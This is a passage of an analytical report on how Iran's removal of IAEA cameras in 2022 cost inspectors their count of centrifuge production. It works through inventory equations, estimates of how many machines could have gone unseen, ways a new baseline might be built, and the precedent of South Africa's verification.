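Iran began to respond before the vote. On 8 June, its atomic energy organisation announced that it was cutting off the cameras associated with two measuring instruments, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. Accounts differ on whether it switched off the instruments or only two cameras pointed at them.

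### Who removed the equipment

Later on 8 June, Grossi received a short letter from Iran. In it, Iran said that the JCPOA cameras and both instruments "will be removed" and asked the agency to arrange for inspectors to be present. This applied to all 27 JCPOA cameras in the country.

IAEA inspectors took down the cameras on Iran's orders between 9 and 11 June, though news reports often described Iran as removing them. State media did show workers disconnecting the power from two of the cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*. The inspectors started with the Tehran Research Centre and the workshops at Esfahan. By agreement with Iran's atomic energy organisation, they stored the equipment and its recordings at each site under IAEA seals.

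At Karaj a year earlier, Iranian staff had taken down the cameras themselves, and the agency never recovered the recording from one of them. This time inspectors handled every camera, so they knew what had gone into storage and in what condition. But the recordings were still on Iranian sites, where Iran could get to them. Grossi answered "Not clear" when a journalist asked what would happen to the data Iran already held.

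### What the equipment had watched

The IAEA did not publish how many of the 27 cameras were at each site, but its September report shows what they covered.

| What the equipment watched | Type of equipment | When inspectors removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Production of rotor tubes and bellows, including at Esfahan and Natanz | Cameras | 9–11 June |
| Mechanical testing of centrifuges | Cameras | 9–11 June |
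| Centrifuges and related equipment in storage, including spare IR-1s for the main plant at Natanz | Cameras | 10 June |
| Production of uranium ore concentrate, the powder made from mined uranium | Cameras | 11 June |
| Enrichment level of the uranium gas at the main plant at Natanz | On-line enrichment monitor | 10 June |
| Output of the heavy-water plant at Khondab | Flow monitor | 11 June |

Some press accounts placed both instruments at Natanz, but the flow monitor was at the heavy water plant at Khondab and had no bearing on the centrifuge count. Heavy water is used in a type of reactor that can run on natural uranium and is well suited to making plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons instead of enriched uranium.

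Under the JCPOA, Iran had put thousands of surplus centrifuges into storage. Inspectors can count the machines in a new cascade, but they also need to know whether those machines came from storage or from a workshop, because only new machines add to Iran's total. The cameras in the storage areas helped show this. Albright and colleagues pointed out in September that nobody outside Iran could tell whether the machines in the newly installed IR-1 and IR-2m cascades were new or had come from storage.

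Iran was also installing centrifuges quickly. In late February, the main plant at Natanz had no IR-6 cascades. By 6 September it had three in operation, or about 500 machines, based on the Arms Control Association's estimate of around 1,000 for six cascades. Inspectors could verify the installed machines, but not how many more IR-6s Iran had made over the same months.

About 40 other IAEA cameras stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. These operated under the safeguards agreement, so they covered nuclear material and could not replace the cameras in rotor workshops.

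Iran's atomic energy organisation said that more than 80 per cent of the agency's cameras operated under the safeguards agreement and would carry on as before, Dawn reported. That does not fit the other figures. Grossi put the number of remaining cameras at "40 something", and even 49 out of 76 would be only 64 per cent. Iran may have been counting differently, but it did not publish a breakdown.

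### Goodwill or obligation

Iran mainly argued that it had never owed the IAEA these cameras. In a statement quoted by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Iran's cooperation came from "goodwill" and that the agency had failed to appreciate this and treated it as a duty. The organisation's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, added that Iran would continue to meet its commitments under the safeguards agreement. According to Press TV's *Iran mulls 'additional measures' after turning off IAEA cameras, committed to safeguards* (2022), he also said the step was in line with the law that Iran's parliament passed in December 2020 after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

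Eslami called the draft censure resolution political and said the case against Iran rested on fake documents. The foreign ministry described Iran's response as "firm and proportionate".

Iran was right that its safeguards agreement did not require the cameras, and Grossi himself described the equipment as going beyond the agreement. "Goodwill" is a less convincing explanation for why the cameras were there, because Iran had accepted monitoring in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran could reply that the United States had left the deal in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. "Goodwill" fits better after February 2021, when the cameras ran under a temporary understanding that Iran had chosen to make and kept extending.

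Iran ended the arrangement only when the board was about to censure it, and Iranian officials had warned that they would respond to a resolution. The law of December 2020 doesn't explain the timing, because the cameras kept running for more than 15 months after it took effect.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom condemned Iran for responding to the board's concerns by cooperating even less. In a joint statement, they warned that removing the cameras put at risk the IAEA's ability to restore continuity of knowledge, "including on the production of centrifuges" (German Federal Foreign Office, *JCPoA*, 2022). Laura Holgate, the American ambassador to the IAEA, denied that the United States had sought the censure for political reasons and said it wanted credible explanations from Iran.

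The three European governments also made a legal argument at the Security Council, stressing in the UK government's *Iran should take this opportunity to conclude the deal* that the IAEA had received its mandate to monitor the JCPOA directly from the council. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the cameras were a private favour to the agency. It is weaker as proof that Iran had to keep them, because a mandate for the IAEA to monitor the deal is not the same as a duty in Iran's safeguards agreement. The more persuasive complaint is that Iran's response had so little to do with the censure. The board had asked about uranium at three old sites, and removing cameras from centrifuge workshops did not answer its questions.

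### Grossi's "fatal blow"

Grossi held a press conference in Vienna on 9 June, as inspectors began removing the cameras, with a similar camera beside him. A journalist asked whether the removals ended any possibility of restoring continuity of knowledge. Grossi replied that they did not quite, but came "very, very, very close", according to the partial transcript in The Iran Primer's *Part 3*.

Inspectors had already been unable to watch the recordings, and now the cameras would stop making them. Grossi was concerned that the agency would be unable to provide a baseline if Iran and the other parties later revived the JCPOA. Once that was lost, he said, "it's anybody's guess". The parties would need the baseline to decide what Iran had to reduce.

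One journalist objected that the IAEA could establish a new baseline. Grossi called this speculation, but accepted that the agency would then have to compare Iran's declarations with what it knew and review everything thoroughly. He said it could not give the parties "the accuracy that they require".

At the end, he was asked whether the JCPOA would be dead if the parties did not revive it within about four weeks. He gave his best-known reply, "This would be a fatal blow." He meant a blow to the future of the deal if the cameras stayed off for that long. He did not say that the centrifuge record was already beyond repair.

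Asked whether Iran could now make centrifuges without the IAEA being able to verify it, he spoke only of "less transparency" and "more doubt, uncertainty". According to news reports of the same event, he warned more bluntly that Iran could divert new machines to unknown locations. He did not allege in either remark that Iran had done so.

### The flow-forming machine

On 29 August 2022, at Iran's request, inspectors also removed the seals from a flow-forming machine that Iran had previously used to make centrifuge parts. They had sealed it in December 2021, and removing the seals left it with neither a seal nor a camera. The IAEA did not report where the machine was or what Iran wanted it for, and such machines have other industrial uses.

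## Why the lost period cannot be reconstructed

By September 2022, inspectors could no longer see the flow-forming machine, among many other things. They could still count the centrifuges in Iran's enrichment halls, but they could no longer tell from that count how many centrifuges Iran had in total.

### The inventory equation

The bookkeeping that paragraph 80 of the JCPOA set up for rotor tubes also works for finished centrifuges:

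*present stock = verified starting stock + production − machines broken or scrapped*

Inspectors who know the three terms on the right can calculate how many centrifuges Iran should have. If Iran shows them fewer, some are missing. Under the JCPOA, the IAEA could check every term. Its November 2024 report lists the checks that Iran no longer allowed, including several that applied directly to terms in the equation.

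| Term | How the IAEA checked it | What happened to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified starting stock | Inspectors counted and numbered rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside centrifuges | Inspectors last did this in February 2021 |
| Production | Iran declared what it made, and cameras watched the machines that made it | Iran withheld declarations and recordings from February 2021, and the cameras came down in June 2022 |
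| Machines broken or scrapped | Cameras watched mechanical tests, centrifuges in storage, and spares leaving storage to replace failed machines | Iran withheld the recordings from February 2021, and the cameras came down in June 2022 |
| Present stock | Inspectors counted centrifuges in the enrichment halls, and cameras watched those in storage | Counts in the halls continued until June 2025, but the IAEA lost its view of storage in February 2021 |

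The starting stock is the only term on the right that the IAEA still knows. Without the other two, inspectors can't calculate how many centrifuges Iran should have, so they can compare their count only with Iran's own declaration.

Suppose that Iran started with 1,000 centrifuges, made 600 more and broke 100. It would then have 1,500. But it could declare that it had made 400 and broken 200, and show inspectors 1,200 machines. The inspectors would count 1,200, check the sum and find that everything matched. Iran would have another 300 somewhere else, made up of 200 that it left out of its production figure and 100 that it falsely reported as broken. In general:

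*hidden stock = production left out of the declaration + breakages that never happened*

Inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA uses both words for Iran's declarations of nuclear material, and they also apply to centrifuges. In this example, Iran's list of 1,200 machines is correct, because all 1,200 exist, but it isn't complete.

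Inspectors can confirm that the list is correct by looking at each machine on it. To find out about the other 300, they would have to search everywhere Iran might keep a centrifuge, or know independently how many it had made and broken, as they knew when they could watch the recordings.

### How large a hidden stock could be

Inspectors can still put a ceiling on what they didn't see. Iran can't have made more centrifuges than its workshops were able to produce:

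*greatest possible production = months unwatched × highest plausible monthly rate*

The largest possible hidden stock is roughly that number minus the new machines that Iran can show. It grows as long as nobody is watching and Iran could be making more machines than it shows. This maximum depends heavily on the production rate, and the public evidence suggests two very different rates.

The lower figure comes from the press report that Karaj made parts for about 170 advanced centrifuges in about three months of 2021. That is about 57 a month, or roughly one cascade every three months if each cascade has 166 machines, as the first IR-6 cascades at Fordow did.

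The higher figure comes from the enrichment halls. Albright and colleagues estimated that nearly 7,400 advanced centrifuges were installed at Natanz and Fordow in May 2024. Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, later estimated that Iran had about 14,700 installed just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The increase of 7,300 over about twelve and a half months averages about 580 a month, enough to fill three and a half cascades.

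The table below applies both rates to three lengths of time.

| Time unwatched | At 57 a month | At 580 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, the longest gap the IAEA thought in June 2022 that it might tolerate | About 50 machines (a third of a cascade) | About 530 machines (3 cascades) |
| 11 months, the time the Esfahan workshops went without cameras | About 620 machines (4 cascades) | About 6,400 machines (38 cascades) |
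| 36 months, from the removal of the cameras to the June 2025 strikes | About 2,000 machines (12 cascades) | About 20,900 machines (126 cascades) |

For scale, in November 2024 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow with one pair of linked cascades, containing 335 IR-6 centrifuges in total.

These figures are for total production, and inspectors saw much of that production once Iran installed it. The IAEA's figures for early September 2022 add up to about 15 full cascades of advanced machines at Natanz and Fordow, or some 2,500 centrifuges. By June 2025, Iran had therefore installed about 12,000 more. Subtracting those from the 20,900 it could have made at the higher rate leaves about 9,000 centrifuges, or 54 cascades, that it could have hidden. If some of the 12,000 came from older stock, more of the new machines would be unaccounted for.

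Nothing suggests that Iran really hid 9,000 centrifuges. The figure is only what the arithmetic allows when no record exists to rule it out.

The lower rate is too low for these years. At 57 a month, Iran would have made about 2,000 centrifuges in three years, far fewer than the 12,000 it installed. The reported figure covers one workshop in the months after an attack, and Iran opened two more workshops in early 2022.

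### Installing centrifuges is not the same as making them

The higher rate measures how fast Iran installed centrifuges, not how fast it made them. The IAEA's tables show that installation happened in bursts. Iran added no advanced cascades between the agency's February and May 2024 reports, then 19 by late August and another six by early November. The 19 cascades contained more than 3,000 centrifuges, so for about three months Iran was installing over 1,000 a month, nearly twice the average for the year. A workshop that makes precision parts on a limited set of machines is unlikely to vary its output that sharply.

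Fordow is the clearest example. On 9 and 10 June 2024, Iran told the IAEA that it would install eight cascades of 174 IR-6s there within three to four weeks. By 11 June, inspectors found two of them complete, according to Israel National News (2024), which cites Reuters. Those two cascades needed 348 centrifuges, or about six months of production at the rate reported for Karaj, so Iran must have had them ready.

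This is not necessarily suspicious, since any plant operator would want the machines on hand before starting to install them. But it means that in June 2024 Iran had a stock of uninstalled centrifuges that inspectors could not count. Inspectors learned about them only when Iran chose to install them.

Iran's production rate could therefore have been higher or lower than the 580 centrifuges a month it installed. It was lower if Iran made many of those machines before May 2024 and stored them, and higher if Iran made others that it never installed.

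Stockpiling can explain only part of the increase. At 57 a month, Iran would have made about 700 centrifuges between May 2024 and June 2025, so the other 6,600 must already have been in storage. Making those at the same rate would have taken more than nine years. Production almost certainly sped up a great deal after 2021, but the installation figures can't show when or by how much.

Inspectors would normally estimate the ceiling on the production rate from how many filament-winding machines a workshop has, how many hours they run and how many tubes fail inspection. The IAEA lost access to this information too. It also can't be sure that it knows about every workshop. Albright and colleagues point out that Iran has already secretly moved manufacturing equipment to undeclared sites. A workshop unknown to inspectors would add to the rate without appearing in any estimate.

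A small error in the assumed production rate adds up over time. If the true maximum were 100 centrifuges a month higher than an inspector assumed, the inspector's upper limit on the total would be 3,600 machines too low after 36 months, or nearly 22 cascades.

The number of installed centrifuges is much more certain, because inspectors saw them. The IAEA reported 125 full-size cascades with "over 20 000 centrifuges" before the strikes, while Albright's institute estimated nearly 22,000. The two figures are compatible, since 125 cascades of 174 machines would total 21,750.

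### Breakages as a second hiding place

Even with a perfect record of production, inspectors couldn't be sure how many centrifuges Iran had unless they could also check how many had broken, because Iran could report a working machine as scrapped and keep it.

The JCPOA dealt with this by linking breakages to withdrawals from storage. Iran could take out a spare IR-1 to replace one that had failed, and cameras at the main Natanz plant recorded the spares leaving. The IAEA reported in November 2022 that it had not seen those recordings since February 2021, and that there were none for the period after 10 June 2022. It also could no longer monitor mechanical testing, in which Iran spins centrifuges without uranium and some may break.

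A false breakage figure may be harder to disprove than a false production figure. Making a centrifuge uses material and machine time, which should leave traces in a workshop's records. If Iran says that 200 rotors shattered during tests in 2023 and that it threw away the pieces, an inspector who arrives years later has little to examine.

The strikes of June 2025 made this problem far worse. Albright's institute concluded that the strikes destroyed or disabled every centrifuge installed at Iran's enrichment plants. Inspectors at least know roughly what was in the halls, because they last visited the main Natanz plant on 27 May, Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June.

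They have no such figure for centrifuges and rotors that Iran had not installed. The IAEA reported, based on satellite images, that the attacks destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a building at the Tehran Research Centre and a centrifuge workshop in Esfahan. The images can't show how many rotors were inside, so Iran could now claim that almost any number of missing rotors were destroyed there.

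Iran may also have moved some equipment before it was hit. On 13 June, the day the attacks began, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. No equivalent rule covered the transfer of unused centrifuges.

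Inspectors then also lost count of the centrifuges in the halls. They left Iran by the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. In February 2026, Iran wrote that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of further attack (IAEA, 2026).

### Why inspectors can't assume that a gap was innocent

Inspectors could fill the gap by assuming that Iran kept producing at the same rate. If the sealed recordings showed Iran making enough rotor tubes for 100 centrifuges a month in early 2022, inspectors could assume it made enough for 100 a month after the cameras came down. A factory manager who lost a month of paperwork might reasonably estimate production this way.

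Production during a monitoring gap can be estimated from monitored periods when the reason for the gap has nothing to do with what happened during it. In Iran, the government being inspected ordered the cameras taken down, knew exactly when they stopped, and could plan around it, so production while the cameras were running is a poor guide to what was produced during the gap.

The IAEA made the same point in November 2022, when it reported that it could not exclude activity after June 2022 at levels "significantly different" from what it had seen before. By May 2023, it said more specifically that production might have been "significantly higher".

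If the IAEA filled gaps with an average, it would also show other governments how to hide production. A state could arrange for a camera to fail, make as many centrifuges as it liked and have the agency record a normal month. Inspectors therefore have to allow for the same range of possibilities whether a recording was lost by accident or on purpose. The recording from Karaj was probably lost by accident, but inspectors can't work out from that how many rotor tubes it showed.

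The IAEA says it can't tell whether Iran diverted centrifuges, and it has not claimed that Iran did. The range always includes the possibility that Iran hid nothing.

### How one missing recording weakens the others

Suppose Iran released the three surviving recordings from Karaj, and they showed workers making rotor tubes for 40 centrifuges in the month before the attack, but Iran declared that it had made tubes for 50. The fourth camera might have recorded workers making tubes for the other 10, or for 30. Inspectors could have confirmed or rejected the declared figure if they had all four recordings and a clear view of the whole workshop, but from three they can conclude only that Iran made tubes for at least 40 centrifuges.

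The surviving recordings could still expose a false declaration. If Iran declared fewer rotor tubes than the footage showed, inspectors would know the declaration was wrong. But partial footage can establish only the minimum number Iran made, and inspectors count rotor tubes to establish a maximum.

An error in the count also carries forward. If Iran made 20 more centrifuges in June 2021 than the IAEA estimated, every later total would be 20 too low. Even perfect footage from 2022 would show only how the stock changed that year, not how large it was at the start.

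That is why a probable one-month gap, followed by six months without cameras at one workshop, affected what the IAEA could conclude about a much longer period. On 9 June 2022, the IAEA said that the loss of data at Karaj meant it could not have full continuity of knowledge of rotor tube and bellows production since 23 February 2021. It also could not rule out production at Karaj before the new cameras arrived in December 2021.

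The practical damage at that stage was modest. At the reported rate, Iran would have made about a third of a cascade of centrifuges in the missing month and about two cascades in the six months without cameras. The second figure is probably too high, since the workshop reportedly didn't restart until August. Inspectors might have accepted that much uncertainty if the other recordings had supported Iran's account.

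### How the IAEA's assessment changed

In June 2022, the IAEA still said that the recordings collected up to then would let it check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with everything else it knew, even though it could not recover the full record. This is a lower standard than continuity of knowledge, because the IAEA could find no contradiction in Iran's account and still be unable to show that the account is complete.

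Removing the cameras put even this lower standard at risk. The agency said it "may still be able" to make the check if the existing recordings stayed under seal and the cameras returned within three to four weeks. A longer interruption would require "significantly more stringent safeguards measures".

The cameras were not restored in time. More than 12 weeks had passed by 7 September, when the IAEA reported what it would now need. Iran would have to hand over all its records, and inspectors would have to check them, apply additional measures and find the sealed recordings complete and accurate. Even then, the agency said, "considerable challenges would remain" in reconciling Iran's declared inventory with the situation before 21 February 2021.

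In November, after five months without cameras, the IAEA began to write about establishing a new baseline instead of trying to repair the old record. It expected this to take a considerable time and to involve "a degree of uncertainty" that would grow the longer the situation lasted.

Iran let some cameras return after Grossi and Eslami issued a joint statement in March 2023, and inspectors installed them in the Esfahan workshops on 2 and 3 May. But the IAEA reported in September that it had no access to the recordings. By May 2024, according to Albright and colleagues, Iran was refusing to hand over footage unless other countries lifted sanctions.

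Even with the new cameras, the IAEA wrote later that May that it "would not be able to re-establish continuity of knowledge" if Iran returned to the JCPOA. In September it described the remaining task as trying to "minimize the margin of error". In November the IAEA (2023) repeated the conditional wording it had used in May.

In February 2024, the IAEA (2024) dropped the condition about Iran returning to the deal and stated that it "has lost continuity of knowledge" of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. It repeated the sentence in May and August.

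The best-known wording came on 19 November 2024, when the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, "which it will not be possible to restore". The matching sentence in the February, May and August reports lacks those words, so they probably first appeared in November 2024. The IAEA (2025) repeated them in May 2025 and again in September, after the strikes.

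The IAEA reported nothing about the workshops that explains why it added the words that month. In the report, it attributed the loss to more than three and a half years without JCPOA monitoring, so time seems to have been the main reason. In the text of his statement to the board that month, Grossi said that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge, but not that the loss was permanent (IAEA, 2024).

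### Whether "not possible" is a finding or a judgement

In one sense, this is a very simple technical finding, since nobody can go back and film a workshop in 2021. The IAEA could therefore have said "not possible to restore" as soon as the Karaj workshop lost its cameras. In June 2022 it said almost exactly that about rotor tubes and bellows, so the November 2024 wording added very little to the technical case.

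Inspectors might still be able to estimate the number of centrifuges. The IAEA referred to a "margin of error" and a new baseline, which implies that it thought it could reach some figure. It would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and the governments relying on the figure would have to decide how large an error they could accept. A government that only wanted to limit the number of machines installed at Natanz could accept a much larger error than one worried about a small hidden plant.

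The limit of three to four weeks was also a judgement, since nothing physical happens to the evidence in the fifth week. The IAEA did not publish a calculation, but the limit makes sense if the agency expected Iran to produce centrifuges at about the rate reported for Karaj, because Iran could then have made only about 50 in the gap. Four weeks would look generous if Iran was making 580 a month, because it could then have made more than 500.

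The agency may have chosen a short limit for tactical reasons, because it wanted the cameras back and a deadline put pressure on Iran. That would not make its later assessments wrong. By November 2024, the cameras had been gone from most places for 29 months, and Iran had shown that it could fill two cascades at Fordow within days from a stock that inspectors had not counted.

The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reports that diplomats expected a new deal to have the IAEA fill the gaps as far as it could, and that some gaps had lasted too long to be filled completely. Production records and other remedial measures could narrow the range of estimates, but they would not restore a single verified number.

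The sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 would be the best evidence for that period, if they still exist. Inspectors stored them at the sites where the cameras had been, and the strikes of June 2025 hit several of those sites.

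## How a new baseline could be built

If Iran cooperated, inspectors could establish a new baseline by counting the centrifuges it has now, then keep track of what it makes from then on. Working out how many centrifuges Iran has made since February 2021, and what became of them, would be much harder. In November 2022 the IAEA wrote that it could establish a baseline for future monitoring "in time", but it did not say that it could fully account for past production.

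### The IAEA's remedial steps

The IAEA has described the work in several reports since September 2022. The November 2022 version starts with the recordings under seal and moves on to evidence that Iran would have to supply:

1. Check that the recordings from 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022 are intact, complete and accurate.
2. Compare them with Iran's declarations for the same months.
3. Obtain all related records from Iran.
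4. Test those records through additional inspections, including those the Additional Protocol allows.

In May 2023 the IAEA said it would also have to check the recordings from the cameras it had just reinstalled in Esfahan.

Inspectors would first check the seals on the stored recordings, then check the digital signature on each picture, and then look for gaps in the timestamps. If they found no problems, they would know that the pictures were genuine and that no stretch of time was missing. The work would be slow, because 27 cameras would have taken about 18 million pictures if they had all run for the full 472 days at one picture a minute, although software can pick out the ones in which something moved. The check fails if a memory card is unreadable or no longer exists.

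The comparison with Iran's declarations would work best if Iran had to submit them before anyone opened the recordings. Otherwise Iran could wait to learn which recordings were readable and adjust its figures. Inspectors would count the tubes coming off each machine in the recordings, which could expose a declaration that was too low but could not rule out production off camera. Iran also knows that Karaj had no cameras for the second half of 2021, so if it wanted to hide some tubes, it would leave out ones it made then.

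Production records matter most for the period after June 2022, when most workshops had no cameras. A workshop that makes precision parts normally generates a lot of paperwork, such as slips for fibre taken from the store, test results for each tube, lists of rejects and delivery notes to the assembly hall. A clerk who falsified one of these records would have to falsify the others to match.

The old recordings would help here too. If Iran's paperwork for March 2022 matched the recordings from that month, inspectors would have some reason to trust the paperwork for March 2023. It would not be a very strong reason, because Iran knew which months the cameras covered and has had years to prepare false records. Iran could cheat more easily by leaving one workshop out of the records entirely, since the remaining records would still agree with each other.

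The last step is physical inspection. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could again demand access to buildings on nuclear sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already on the site. A visit can confirm that a storeroom holds the 300 rotors listed in the records, but it provides only weak evidence of what happened in a building in 2023 if Iran has since emptied it.

Inspectors also need to know where to go. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA in June 2025, but inspectors had to cancel their first visit because the Israeli attacks began on the day it was planned. According to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026.

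The Additional Protocol does not include a tube count, which is probably one reason the IAEA called "specific arrangements" with Iran indispensable in September 2023.

### Checking the paperwork against physical evidence

Inspectors would trust Iran's records more if they agreed with something that is harder to forge. Carbon fibre is an obvious candidate, because Iran's advanced centrifuges need it for their rotor tubes. If inspectors knew how much fibre Iran had obtained and how much was left, they could estimate how many machines it had made:

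*machines made = fibre used × (1 − share wasted) ÷ fibre in each machine*

Suppose Iran had used 18,000 kg of fibre and each machine contained 1 kg, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. Iran would have made 14,400 machines if it wasted 20 per cent of the fibre and 16,200 if it wasted 10 per cent. It could therefore hide 1,800 machines, or about ten cascades, by claiming the higher rate when the lower one was true. Inspectors could narrow this range by watching the same workers wind tubes for a few weeks, although the workers could deliberately waste more fibre than usual.

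The estimate also depends on inspectors knowing about all the fibre, which they probably don't, because Iran was already using some unmonitored fibre before 2021. Inspectors could use maraging steel for a similar check on the IR-2m's bellows, but not on the IR-4's.

The machines that shape the tubes also hold some evidence of how much they have been used. Rollers and mandrels wear down, and electronic controllers often log running hours. An engineer might be able to tell whether a flow-forming machine had made hundreds of tubes or thousands. But Iran could replace the worn parts or wipe the log. It could also claim that the flow-forming machine inspectors unsealed in August 2022 had made only other products since then, and wear alone would not disprove this.

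Serial numbers can reveal more than the number of parts on display. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was making. For August 1942 they estimated 327 tanks a month. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had put the figure at 1,550. If a factory numbers its products consecutively from 1, and an analyst sees a random sample of them, a good estimate of the total is:

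*total = highest number seen + (highest number seen ÷ sample size) − 1*

An inspector who examined 100 rotors and found that the highest serial number was 990 would estimate a total of about 999. But Iran would choose which rotors to show, whereas the German army did not choose which tanks the Allies captured. Iran could also give hidden rotors a separate series of numbers, or none.

The numbers that inspectors themselves put on rotor tubes under the JCPOA may be more useful. If they are still legible, they would identify tubes from before February 2021, so inspectors could separate old machines from new ones in any group that Iran showed them. They could not do this in June 2024. They watched trucks bring IR-6 centrifuges into Fordow but had no idea where the machines had come from, an official told Reuters, whose article The Jerusalem Post carried.

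Counting the metal end caps from broken rotors could help inspectors check how many centrifuges Iran had actually scrapped. The caps probably survive a crash better than the tube between them. This works only if Iran kept the pieces, and it would have had little reason to do so before the deal's monitoring resumed.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unused carbon fibre and steel | Years, but used material appears only in records | Iran has a supply that inspectors don't know about |
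| Wear on machines | Until someone replaces the worn parts | The machine made other products |
| Electronic machine logs | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Iran edits the log or replaces the controller |
| Serial numbers | As long as the part, if they stay legible | Hidden parts have different numbers |
| Scrapped rotors | Decades, if someone keeps them | Iran threw them away, or says it did |
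| Foreign suppliers' sales records | Often years, and outside Iran's control | Iran bought through smugglers or made the material itself |
| Interviews with workers | Memories fade within years | Officials coach the workers or sit in on the interview |

Iran holds most of the evidence that lasts. Foreign suppliers' records are the main exception, but they have become less useful as Iran has learned to make more of its own materials. Interviews are unreliable for counting, since few people could remember how many tubes they made in a particular month three years ago. They are better for finding leads, such as the name of a workshop missing from the records.

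### The cameras that returned in 2023

The IAEA got a chance to begin some of this work on 4 March 2023, when Grossi and Eslami issued a joint statement even vaguer than the one they had argued over in 2021. According to the IAEA's *Joint Statement by the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (2023), Iran would allow "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities" on "a voluntary basis", and the two sides would settle the details at a technical meeting. The statement does not mention cameras, centrifuge workshops or recordings.

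Grossi described a much larger promise, saying that Iran had pledged to restore cameras and other equipment, according to PBS's *Head of UN nuclear watchdog says Iran pledges more access for inspectors* (2023). He said this included equipment to monitor rotor and bellows production, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comments on the Recent IAEA NPT Safeguards Report*. But remarks by Kamalvandi, the Iranian spokesman, soon raised doubts about whether Iran would accept equipment at new sites. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* also said it was unclear whether inspectors would see the recordings.

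The IAEA did not see the recordings. On 7 June, a month after it installed the cameras at Esfahan, Iran stated that the joint statement did not cover recordings from those cameras or the older ones from 2021 and 2022. Grossi told the board that month that there had been progress, but "not as much as I had hoped" (IAEA (2023)).

It was also unclear which machines the cameras could see. Kamalvandi said that inspectors had reinstalled ten cameras at Isfahan and that these covered the production line Iran had moved from Karaj, according to Iran International's *Iran Says 10 IAEA Cameras Reinstalled In Esfahan Nuclear Site*. Yet inspectors had found the Karaj machines at Natanz in April 2022. Iran may have moved them again, or Kamalvandi may have meant Isfahan province, which includes Natanz. In August 2023 Iran refused to let the IAEA install cameras at another place where it made rotor tubes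 and bellows. A month later the agency asked for cameras in the workshops at Natanz. If the Karaj machines were still there, Iran could have run them without cameras since June 2022.

The IAEA struggled even to service its cameras at Esfahan. The cameras were due for service every three months, but Iran let inspectors in for the first service only after four months, on 2 September 2023. Inspectors returned on 30 December (IAEA, 2024) and, after two letters from the agency, on 21 May 2024, nearly five months later (IAEA, 2024). They asked to return on 21 August, but Iran did not reply (IAEA, 2024). At each service, inspectors had to leave the recordings at the workshops under IAEA and Iranian seals.

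In September 2023 the agency proposed a modest compromise in which inspectors would install the cameras at Natanz and make a limited number of consistency checks on the stored recordings during their regular service visits. The checks might have shown whether the recordings were usable, but would not have provided a full production count. The IAEA reported that Iran called the proposals "not acceptable" and offered no alternative. Eslami had already told Grossi that he did not expect significant progress while sanctions remained. By February 2025, 21 months had passed without significant progress (IAEA (2025)).

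The IAEA therefore received no production data from the 2023 cameras. If Iran had handed over all the data, inspectors could have followed production at Esfahan from May 2023, which would have been very useful for estimating a monthly rate. They would still have had no starting figure for the stock, and no recordings from the previous 11 months or from any other workshop.

### South Africa's enriched uranium

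Inspectors have reconstructed a country's secret nuclear history before. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that October. It had been enriching uranium outside full safeguards since the 1970s, so inspectors had to check whether the inventory was complete.

They measured the material South Africa still had and went through years of operating records from its pilot enrichment plant. They could then check the records with a simple balance:

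*U-235 fed into the plant = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the waste + losses*

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent U-235, so a plant that used 100 tonnes of it took in about 711 kg of U-235. If the waste still contained 500 kg, the other 211 kg must have gone into the enriched product or been lost. An operator who wanted to hide some of the product would also have to falsify the amount of uranium fed in or tamper with the waste.

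In 1992 the IAEA reported that the first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the U-235, although it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors examined the dismantling records and traced the weapons' uranium back into the inventory. That September the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

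That took about two years, and the IAEA was not ready to conclude until around 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa was an unusually easy case because it had given up its weapons by choice, kept detailed operating records and invited inspectors to go almost anywhere. Even so, inspectors could not measure everything precisely, and they accepted a material balance that agreed within the expected errors.

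Inspectors could check how many nuclear weapons South Africa had made, even though it had destroyed much of the documentation, because each weapon had contained a large amount of highly enriched uranium. An unused centrifuge rotor contains none, so inspectors cannot check the number of rotors in the same way.

Uranium can remain detectable for many years, as inspections in Iran have shown. According to the IAEA, the plant at Varamin stopped work in 2003 and most of its buildings were gone by the end of 2004, but inspectors still found uranium particles in samples they took there in August 2020. At Turquzabad, satellite images showed someone scraping the ground from November 2018, and inspectors still found particles there three months later.

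Measuring uranium can also reveal an error in old accounts. Iran experimented with making uranium metal at a laboratory in Tehran between 1995 and 2000. In 2022 it dissolved waste and metal from the laboratory containing 302.7 kg of uranium, and inspectors found less uranium than Iran had declared. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024. But if the waste held less uranium than Iran had said in 2003 and 2004, some of the uranium from the experiments was missing. The IAEA told Iran this in May 2024, and Iran rejected the finding that autumn.

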